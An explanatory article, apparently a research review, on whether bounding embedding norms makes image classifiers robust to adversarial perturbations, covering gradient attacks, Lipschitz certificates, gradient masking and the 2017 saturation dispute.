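# Do bounded embedding norms make neural networks robust to adversarial attacks?

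## What does it mean to bound an embedding, and what counts as robustness?

An embedding, or feature vector, is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input and passes to its final classifier. Most networks don't limit the size of these numbers, but some pass each number through a bounded function, shorten any vector that exceeds a chosen length, or map all vectors into the inside of a ball. Such limits matter for security because image classifiers make serious errors on images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Some researchers report that networks with bounded embeddings make fewer of these errors. Others find that the limit only keeps the computation numerically stable, or that it blocks the usual attacks but the network still misclassifies other slightly altered images.

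### Where the bound goes

Nearly all the classifiers in this literature have the same two-part shape. A stack of layers, written φ, turns the input x into the feature vector z = φ(x). A final linear layer then multiplies z by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias b, which gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, write the whole network as

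f(x) = softmax(Wᵀz + b).

The scores are called logits. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to one. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Leaving the bias aside, the logit of class k is the inner product of z with that class's weight vector Wₖ, which equals ‖Wₖ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θₖ, where ‖z‖ is the norm (Euclidean length) of z and θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. A logit can therefore grow because z points more closely in the direction of Wₖ or because z is longer.

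A designer can bound each activation inside the network, the feature vector as a whole, or the logits. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, bounded each activation with a modified ReLU. The ReLU, the standard activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Their version also caps the output at t. Pang and colleagues bounded the feature vector by setting its length to one. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that apply γ · tanh just before softmax, which confines each logit to the range from −γ to γ. They call the inputs to the bounding function pre-logits.

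The effect of a bound depends on where it is applied. If every feature vector has length at most r, then (bias aside) no logit can exceed r‖Wₖ‖, so bounding the features also limits the logits for any fixed set of weights. The reverse is not true, since a network with bounded logits may still have features and pre-logits of any size. Capping each of n non-negative activations at t limits the vector's length only to t√n. With 512 activations and t = 1, the length can still reach about 22.6.

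Four kinds of bound are common. An elementwise squashing function such as tanh bounds each coordinate separately. Clipping rescales a vector to length r if it is longer than r and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Normalisation divides every vector by its own length. The first three behave as follows on a long vector, (3, 4), of length 5, and a short one, (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5.

| Bound | Formula | Result for (3, 4) | Result for (0.3, 0.4) |
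|---|---|---|---|
| Squashing with tanh | zᵢ → tanh(zᵢ) | (0.995, 0.999) | (0.291, 0.380) |
| Clipping, r = 1 | min(1, r/‖z‖) · z | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Normalisation | z/‖z‖ | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Clipping and normalisation give the same result for the long vector but different results for the short one, because clipping only sets a maximum length, while normalisation fixes the length and so discards any information it held. Squashing with tanh limits each coordinate to 1 but not the vector's length, so the long vector ends up with a length of 1.41. It also changes that vector's angle from 53 degrees to 45, because both coordinates end up close to 1.

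The fourth bound is the map into the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. For a ball of radius 1, this map keeps a vector's direction and replaces its length with the tanh of its length, so every vector lands inside the ball. *Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) clips the features before mapping them into the ball.

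### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. It also explains that small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. For a picture of 784 pixels with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 7.84, although each pixel changes by only a tenth of the range from black to white.

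The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, while under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often allow an ℓ∞ change of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so a change within that budget can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, far more than an ℓ2 budget of 0.031 would allow.

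Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest attack still in wide use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes how the loss L, the network's measure of its own error, changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label. FGSM costs one gradient computation. Its purpose is speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and it makes no attempt to find the smallest or best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and looks at the gradient afresh before each one:

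xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The projection Π moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step exceeds the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start PGD from a random point within the budget and treat it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Even FGSM sharply reduces the accuracy of an undefended network. The one they trained on MNIST's handwritten digits scored 99.2% on clean digits but 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1.

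The main defence, and the benchmark for any other, is adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the network while it learns and trains it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each picture is the highest that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The resulting robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 and cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no resistance to PGD, because they had learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces.

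### What a robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. It estimates an ideal quantity, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of inputs for which even the smallest error-causing perturbation is larger than ε. An attack can only give an upper bound on this quantity, because it may miss harmful perturbations that exist. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a widely used public ranking of defences, makes the same point and adds that formal certification methods give a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one.

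A network's measured robust accuracy can vary widely with the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When they computed the seven-step perturbations on a separately trained copy instead, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy trained without adversarial examples, it was 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy. Someone advertising the network could report any of these results under attack as its robust accuracy at that budget. Running PGD for more than twenty steps can lower accuracy further. In tests by Pang and colleagues, a standard adversarially trained network fell from 53.97% under twenty steps to 51.63% under five hundred.

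The budget ε matters as much as the attack. One network may be more robust than another at a small ε and less robust at a larger one, so comparing them at a single budget can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues ranked published defences at budgets other than the customary one, 17 of them moved by at least five places on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm. Single-budget comparisons are nonetheless common. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading machine learning conferences gave results for only one budget.

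A full curve of accuracy against ε also exposes some faulty evaluations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes two simple tests in its checklist: attacks must succeed more often as the budget grows, and accuracy must fall to the level of guessing once the budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues describe an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 against FGSM alone. This result fails the second test, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, leaving the classifier to guess. The 70% accuracy showed only that FGSM had failed to find such changes. Under the same checklist, evaluators must assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This matters particularly for bounded networks, because a bound can flatten the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow (gradient masking).

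### Stable arithmetic and stable decisions

Authors who favour bounds claim two benefits, numerical stability and robustness, which are easy to confuse because both can be called "stability". Numerical stability means that values and gradients stay within what floating-point arithmetic can represent, so that training converges. Robustness means that no input within the budget changes the network's decision.

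Hyperbolic networks show the numerical problem clearly. In 16-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. The map into the Poincaré ball sends a vector of length 5 to a point at distance tanh(5) = 0.99991 from the centre. The computer rounds that distance to 1, which puts the point on the edge, outside the ball itself. *sHGCN* (2025), a paper on hyperbolic networks for graph data, proves that this happens to every vector longer than 5. The vectors (6, 8) and (9, 12), for example, are 5 units apart but map to the same point, so no later layer can distinguish them. Higher precision moves the limit outward. According to the documentation of the software library *hyperbolix* (2026), the limit is a hyperbolic distance of about 14 from the centre for 32-bit numbers and about 24 for 64-bit numbers, compared with about 10 for 16-bit numbers. Programmers therefore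 keep points a small margin away from the edge, as in *PointCHR* (2026), which gives preventing arithmetic overflow as the reason. Very small numbers can also cause errors. *DeepHGCN* (2023) uses clipping because the square of a tiny 32-bit value can be too small for the format to represent, which can lead to an invalid result.

None of this involves an attacker. Mądry and colleagues' undefended digit classifier trained easily to 99.2% accuracy, but it lost most of that accuracy under a single-step FGSM attack.

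The same formula can serve either purpose, depending on r. Guo and colleagues clip the features of their baseline hyperbolic network at r = 15 to avoid numerical problems. In their own method they clip at r = 1, because features near the edge of the ball leave almost no gradient for training the earlier layers. The vector (3, 4) passes through the first network unchanged but shrinks to a fifth of its length in the second. They also report that the second network withstands FGSM and PGD better than a Euclidean one, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

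Bounded embeddings and robustness seem intuitively connected. Zantedeschi and colleagues argue that with ordinary ReLUs, a small disturbance of the input can grow from layer to layer until it activates the wrong class, and that capping each unit's output limits this growth. Similarly, if every feature vector has length at most r, an attacker cannot move an image's feature vector by more than 2r, whereas an unbounded network has no such limit. Whether a move within that limit can change the decision depends on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the best wrong one. It also depends on how far an input change of size ε can move the feature vector, which the network's Lipschitz constant limits.

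## Can a limit on the norm guarantee robustness?

A limit on the norm cannot guarantee robustness. It restricts where a feature vector can lie, but a function with a small range can still change very quickly.

### A small range allows any slope

Consider a classifier that takes a single number x and predicts one class when tanh(kx) is positive and another when it is negative. For every positive k, tanh(kx) lies between −1 and 1, but its slope at x = 0 is k, which the designer can make as large as they like. With k = 1,000, moving x from −0.002 to 0.002 changes tanh(kx) from −0.96 to 0.96.

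A steep slope doesn't necessarily make a classifier fragile either. A classifier that uses the sign of tanh(kx) has its decision boundary at x = 0 for every k > 0. An input's robust radius is its distance from the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class, so the radius at x = 0.1 is 0.1 whether k is 1 or 1,000. The output there increases from about 0.1 to almost exactly 1 between those two values of k, so a larger score doesn't imply a larger radius.

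With other bounded functions, the robust radius does become very small. The output of sin(kx) also stays between −1 and 1, but it changes sign every π/k. With k = 1,000, no input is more than 0.0016 from a boundary. The function f(x) = x is unbounded, yet the robust radius of x = 5 is 5.

Limiting the slope also limits the range, at least for images, but a limit on the range puts no limit on the slope. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3072, or about 55.4, apart. If a network never stretches distances, its feature vectors for any two images are also at most 55.4 apart.

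### What the margin can prove

The Lipschitz constant L of the feature map φ is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combined this constant with the margin to compute a certificate, meaning a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

Suppose a network with a bias-free linear head predicts class i. Its lead over class j is (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀz, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two classes' weight vectors. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the input moves z by at most L‖δ‖, which reduces the lead by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · L‖δ‖. The prediction is safe as long as this reduction is smaller than the lead over every other class. The certified radius is therefore

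ρ = minⱼ (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀz / (L‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖).

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a guaranteed radius for the whole network, equal to the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant from input to logits. The factor of √2 accounts for an attacker's ability to lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's at the same time.

Now add a limit on the norm. If ‖z‖ ≤ R, the lead over class j is at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖R, because an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. The weights cancel, leaving

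ρ ≤ R/L.

The norm limit R caps the margin, so it can only put an upper bound on the certified radius, and a useful radius requires a small L. With R = 1 and L = 10, no input can have a certified radius above 0.1. With the same R and L = 1,000, the upper bound falls to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in a single colour value. Shrinking all the features tenfold doesn't help, because it divides both R and L by ten.

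A limit of R on the embedding norm cannot guarantee robustness if L is unknown, because the limit alone allows an embedding to move by as much as 2R. In a head without biases, the boundary between two classes passes through the origin, so an embedding is never more than R away from it, and a move of 2R is always long enough to cross it. A bias can shift the boundary, but if it shifts the boundary outside the ball of radius R, one of the two classes can never score higher than the other.

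This proof cannot certify a radius larger than R/L, but the true robust radius may be much larger. For tanh(kx) with k = 1,000, R/L is 0.001, although the input x = 0.1 has a true radius of 0.1. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this gap in a small convolutional network. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation needed one of median size 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of the gap came from overestimating L, because their upper bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. When they trained the network to increase its certified radius, the median rose to 1.02, and the perturbations the attack found were typically only 1.7 times the certified radius.

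A large margin also doesn't show that a network is robust when L is unknown. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula above requires a margin of only 0.34.

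### Clipping changes the length and keeps the direction

The class predicted by a bias-free linear head depends only on the feature vector's direction, because multiplying the vector by a positive constant multiplies every logit by the same constant and doesn't change which is largest. For example, if two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the feature vector (3, 4) gives them scores of 3 and 4. Clipped to length 1, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.8) and gives scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The second class scores higher both times, although its softmax probability falls from 73% to 55%.

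The constant can differ between inputs, as it does in clipping and normalisation. Adding clipping to a finished network with such a head therefore leaves every input's class unchanged, so the same adversarial examples exist before and after. If an attack then succeeds less often, it has become worse at finding them. This argument doesn't cover elementwise tanh, which changes a vector's direction, or heads that have a bias or work in hyperbolic space.

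The derivative of clipping shows what happens to a small movement of the feature vector. Inside the ball of radius r, clipping changes nothing. Beyond r, the clipped vector is rz/‖z‖, and differentiating it gives the Jacobian (the matrix that converts a small change in z into the resulting change in the output):

J = (r/‖z‖)(I − ẑẑᵀ), where ẑ = z/‖z‖.

The matrix ẑẑᵀ extracts the part of a step that points along z, so subtracting it from the identity matrix I removes that part. A radial step, which only changes the length of z, therefore becomes zero, while an angular step, at right angles to z, shrinks by the factor r/‖z‖.

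With z = (3, 4) and r = 1 as before, clipping removes a step of 0.1 along (0.6, 0.8) and shrinks a step of 0.1 along (−0.8, 0.6) to 0.02. Clipping also shrinks the vector by the same factor, from length 5 to length 1, so the second step turns it by about 0.02 radians both before and after clipping. Because the angle decides the class, the smaller step is not a gain in robustness.

The Jacobian also shows that clipping never stretches distances. Clipping multiplies the length of a small step by 1 inside the ball and by at most r/‖z‖, which is less than 1, outside it. The straight line between two feature vectors is made up of such steps, so clipping maps it to a path no longer than the line. The clipped vectors are therefore at most as far apart as the originals.

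So clipping can't increase L, but it may not reduce L either. Suppose a network's features have lengths up to 5 and L = 10, which puts the ceiling R/L at 0.5. Clipping at r = 1 reduces R to 1. If the steepest part of φ produces features that already lie inside the ball, L stays at 10 and the ceiling falls to 0.1. The engineer can now prove less robustness, even though the network's true robust radii haven't changed.

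### How a bound could still help

These arguments concern a fixed set of weights. Training a network with a bound from the start produces different weights, which might be more robust.

A limit on the norm helps most directly when it also lowers L, as it does in layers that multiply their inputs together. The function x² has no maximum slope over all numbers, but between −R and R its slope never exceeds 2R. Attention, the operation by which transformers (the architecture behind language models) combine information from different parts of a text, also multiplies inputs by one another, so its slope grows with their size and is bounded only when they are. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins its calculation of a transformer's Lipschitz bound by limiting the norm of the vectors that enter each layer. This limit helps bound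 the slope of the layers that follow, but the network's linear layers still need limits of their own.

A bound might also act as a regulariser, a restriction that steers training towards simpler functions. A network that can't store information in the length of its features has fewer ways to fit its training images, and the functions it learns may be smoother. No theorem guarantees this, so only experiments can establish it.

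A limit on the norm could still improve robustness by changing how training reduces the loss. With the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) from before, the vector (3, 4) has a loss of 0.31 if the second class is correct. Lengthening it to (30, 40) cuts the loss to 0.00005 but leaves its angle from the boundary unchanged. Training can thus reduce the loss without improving robustness. If the features can't be longer than 1, training can't lengthen the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has a loss of 0.60. With fixed weights, it can only reduce the loss by turning the vector away from the boundary, which brings the loss down to 0.22 at best. The limit therefore encourages larger angles. However, the final layer's weights can still grow and lower the loss without changing the angle, unless the designer limits them too.

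These explanations lead to different predictions. If the bound works by reducing L, the slope of φ should be measurably lower. If it works by preventing norms from growing, the angles between features and decision boundaries should be wider. Robust accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these effects from each other or from a failed attack.

### Networks that limit the slope directly

Controlling L itself is more reliable. The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants, so twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 can together stretch them by a factor of more than 3,300. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its weight matrix's largest singular value (also called the spectral norm), and a ReLU by at most 1. If a designer keeps every spectral norm at or below 1, the whole stack is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it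 never increases a distance. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Designers can penalise large norms in the loss, although this only brings the weights close to the target. They can also build each matrix from a formula that can only produce permitted ones, or restrict the optimiser to permitted matrices.

A small L is of little use unless the margins are large enough. To enlarge the margins relative to L, Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2 · c · L to every incorrect logit during training, where c is the radius they wanted to certify. The network can then achieve a low loss only if the correct logit exceeds the others by enough to guarantee that radius. They tested this on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, their network kept 55.1% accuracy, compared with 21.0%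 for a network with ordinary weight decay. On clean images, their network scored 96.4% and the weight-decay network 98.3%. Two methods that only restrained the weight matrices scored 17.9% and 20.4% under attack. They point out that these methods did nothing to enlarge the margins, and that the networks' batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, cancelled out the restraint on the weights.

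The certified results were far weaker than the measured ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee a radius of 0.029 for just over half of the SVHN test images. A modified version of the network raised the radius to 0.08, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 86%.

Certificates have improved greatly since then. Researchers now usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a 1-Lipschitz network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and operations that shift features between neighbouring parts of the image. It compares this network with earlier 1-Lipschitz designs, including AOL and BRONet. The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages, with ε measured in the ℓ2 norm.

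| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 72/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, AOL has the lowest accuracy on clean images and the highest at the largest radius, so the ranking depends on the radius here too. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, Hu and colleagues certified 41.2% of images at ε = 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. They trained a second model for the larger radius ε = 1, and it had 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. The best earlier 1-Lipschitz network in their comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy at that radius.

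These radii are small compared with the changes most attack papers allow. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees protection against an ℓ∞ change of only about 0.65 brightness steps, while the usual limit is 8. Still, the guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented.

The guarantee depends on the software computing L correctly. The usual method for estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a widely used certifier classified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although adversarial examples existed well within that distance. They also note that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

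Some recent work only encourages a small L. In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (ESANN, April 2026), Khalid and Paaßen apply the idea to networks that assign each feature vector to the class of the nearest learned prototype. They prove that if a classifier tolerates any movement of size ε in the feature space, and the feature map is L-Lipschitz, the whole system tolerates any input change of size ε/L. During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the network if the features move further than the image did.

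Random noise is a weak test of the worst case. Suppose φ has a slope of 20 in one of the 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image and is flat in all the others. A random step points almost entirely in the flat directions and typically moves the features by about 0.36 times its own length, well within the limit of 1. An attacker would choose the steep direction. Khalid and Paaßen tested their networks only with FGSM, a one-step attack, and computed no certificates. Their combined method was more robust to this attack than a standard network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, and more robust than versions with only the prototypes or only the penalty. On MNIST its accuracy collapsed only once the digits were so distorted that a person might not recognise them, which may partly reflect the weakness of FGSM. Khalid and Paaßen consider the robustness on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset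 unsatisfactory.

Hyperbolic networks allow a cleaner comparison between limiting range and limiting slope, because all their points already lie inside a ball. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds*, Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues (2026) designed layers for hyperbolic space and other spaces without positive curvature. In the hyperbolic version, each layer pulls points towards a chosen spot on the edge of the ball, in steps small enough that no two points move further apart in hyperbolic distance. Murari and colleagues compared this network with a hyperbolic network without this restriction, on two artificial sets of 4,000 points in a disk. They attacked both networks with 200 steps of a hyperbolic version of PGD, from 20 random starting points.

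On the task with twelve classes arranged by angle, the unrestricted network scored 92.7% on clean points but only 38.7% under attack at a hyperbolic distance of 0.4. The 1-Lipschitz network scored 88.7% and 62.6%. Both networks kept their features in the same ball, so the ball can't explain the difference. A simpler 1-Lipschitz network that could only shift, rotate and reflect the points did about as well, which suggests that the limit on the slope mattered more than the new layers. On the other task, separating an inner disk from a ring around it, the restricted and unrestricted networks almost tied, with accuracies of 88.6% and 88.2% averaged over the tested budgets. These are accuracies under attack on toy data, so they show that limiting the slope can help, but not how much it would help on images.

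Transformers are still far from having a useful guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the parts of a transformer that have no Lipschitz constant and limited the spectral norm of its weight matrices throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. To match the baseline, they had to loosen the weight limits until the Lipschitz bound reached 10²⁶⁴. The true constant is probably far smaller, since multiplying worst cases across layers gives a very loose bound, but a bound that large is too weak to give a useful certificate.

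The largest single activation they observed in that model was 160, about a thousand times smaller than the baseline's 148,480. The model also trained stably without the normalisation layers that transformers usually need, while a version with no weight limits failed during training. These properties did not give it a usable robustness guarantee. They ran their only adversarial test on a small image classifier. Two such networks had the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%, but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbations grew. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

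## How can a bounded network look robust when it is not?

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so both attacks can fail when it is zero or points the wrong way, even if an adversarial input lies well within the perturbation budget. This is called gradient masking, and bounded functions are prone to it because they flatten out as they approach their limits.

### How saturation hides the gradient

The derivative of tanh at u is 1 − tanh²(u), which shrinks quickly as u grows. At u = 20 it is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and tanh(20) is much closer to 1 than that, so the computer stores it as exactly 1 and calculates a derivative of 0. This happens for every u above about 9 in 32-bit arithmetic and above about 19 in 64-bit arithmetic.

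The earlier classifier, which uses the sign of tanh(1,000x), can look robust at x = 0.02 when it is not. The decision boundary is at x = 0, so an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can change the class by moving x to −0.01. The exact slope at x = 0.02 is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, and FGSM uses only the sign of the slope, so with this value it would move x in the right direction. But the computed slope is 0, and the sign of 0 is 0, so FGSM leaves x unchanged and the evaluator records a correct classification under attack. PGD started from the same point does not move either. A random starting point helps only if it lies near the boundary or beyond it.

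In a deep network, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. If every unit in one layer has a computed derivative of zero, and no connection bypasses that layer, the gradient at the input is zero.

Softmax can saturate too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is −log p_y for a correct class y with probability p_y. With sᵢ for the logit of class i, it is

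∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓs_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓsᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is almost 1, every other pᵢ is almost 0, and all the terms vanish together. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this state without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. In its original form, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel and PGD achieved very little. When they divided the logits by a constant before attacking, the same PGD attack found many more adversarial images.

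A bound can reduce or increase gradient masking. If it keeps the logits small, softmax can't saturate, and the bounded network may mask its gradient less than an unbounded one with large logits. If the bound is a tanh just before softmax, the tanh can saturate and mask the gradient instead. A comparison that uses only PGD with cross-entropy may therefore overestimate either network's robustness.

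The type of bound also affects how much it interferes with an attack. A ReLU with a cap has a slope of exactly zero above the cap, even without rounding. Clipping the norm of a long feature vector interferes less, because it shrinks the angular part of the gradient without making it zero, and FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component.

### The dispute of 2017

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, deliberately trained networks to saturate. They accepted the explanation that small pixel changes do damage by adding up in a weighted sum. They argued that the branches that receive signals in biological neurons often act like switches, which limits such sums. To imitate this, they added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every unit towards a flat part of its activation function. For the sigmoid, which squashes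 any number into the range from 0 to 1, the penalty was the function's slope. For the ReLU, it was the unit's positive output, so training pushed outputs towards zero.

They trained networks on MNIST digits and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Their ordinary three-layer sigmoid network scored 97.6% on clean digits and 0% under attack, while the saturated version scored 97.0% and 94.4%. Saturation raised a convolutional network's accuracy under attack from 5.6% to 98.5% and barely changed its accuracy on clean digits. Both saturated networks, trained without attacked images, also beat networks trained on FGSM examples, which scored 81.7% and 83.8% under attack.

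Nayebi and Ganguli then tried stronger attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class. In one case, 30 million steps of gradient descent couldn't make the saturated network classify a 3 as a 7. They also ran 1,000 iterations of L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. L-BFGS always fooled the ordinary network, usually within two iterations, but failed against the saturated one for most pairs of classes.

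Their explanation relied partly on the shape of the function. When they moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another, the saturated network's output stayed flat for long stretches and then changed abruptly. They thought the flat stretches were a likely source of protection. But tanh(1,000x) has the same shape, and an input on one of its flat stretches can still be close to the jump. They also found that saturated networks placed the internal representations of different digits further apart. This could reflect real robustness, but only if crossing that gap also requires a large change to the input.

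Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) proposed a simpler explanation in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*: the attacks had failed because of the limits of computer arithmetic. They trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty and reproduced the apparent robustness. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98.2% of the elements in the gradients used by FGSM were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's and were probably rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

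To restore the attack, they made a copy of the network with a lower sigmoid gain, the factor that multiplies each sigmoid's input, and computed the gradient on that copy. They then tested the original saturated network on the resulting images. The one-dimensional example shows why this works. Lowering the gain from 1,000 to 100 changes the input of tanh at x = 0.02 from 20 to 2. The slope there is about 7, so FGSM moves x to −0.01, which the original classifier gets wrong. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated instead, so they scaled down the outputs of the last layer. The table gives their accuracies in percent.

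| Network | Clean digits | FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98 | 2.5 | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7 | 0.2 | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

The saturated networks that Brendel and Bethge trained were not robust, since a one-step attack, the weakest in common use, brought them down to roughly the level of undefended networks. Brendel and Bethge were more cautious about Nayebi and Ganguli's original networks. They didn't have the code, and they didn't retrain the convolutional network or repeat the long iterative attacks. Nayebi and Ganguli had reported that the image kept changing during their 30 million steps, so the gradient in that run can't have been zero throughout, though it may have consisted largely of rounding errors. Brendel and Bethge concluded that nobody had yet shown the original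 robustness to be more than a numerical effect.

### A squashing function after the last layer

Five years later, *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) presented vanishing gradients as the defence itself. The paper started from defensive distillation, an older method that divides the logits by a large temperature T during training and drops the division at test time. The network then gives the correct class a probability p_y so close to 1 that the gradient factor p_y − 1 is close to zero, which stops attacks that try to raise the loss of the correct class. It doesn't stop a targeted attack, which tries to lower the loss of a chosen wrong class t, because the gradient of that loss contains the factor p_t − 1, which is close to −1. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255, a 20-step attack fooled the paper's distilled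 network on 15.1% of images when any wrong class counted as success, but on 73.1% when it had to produce the class "cars", a harder goal.

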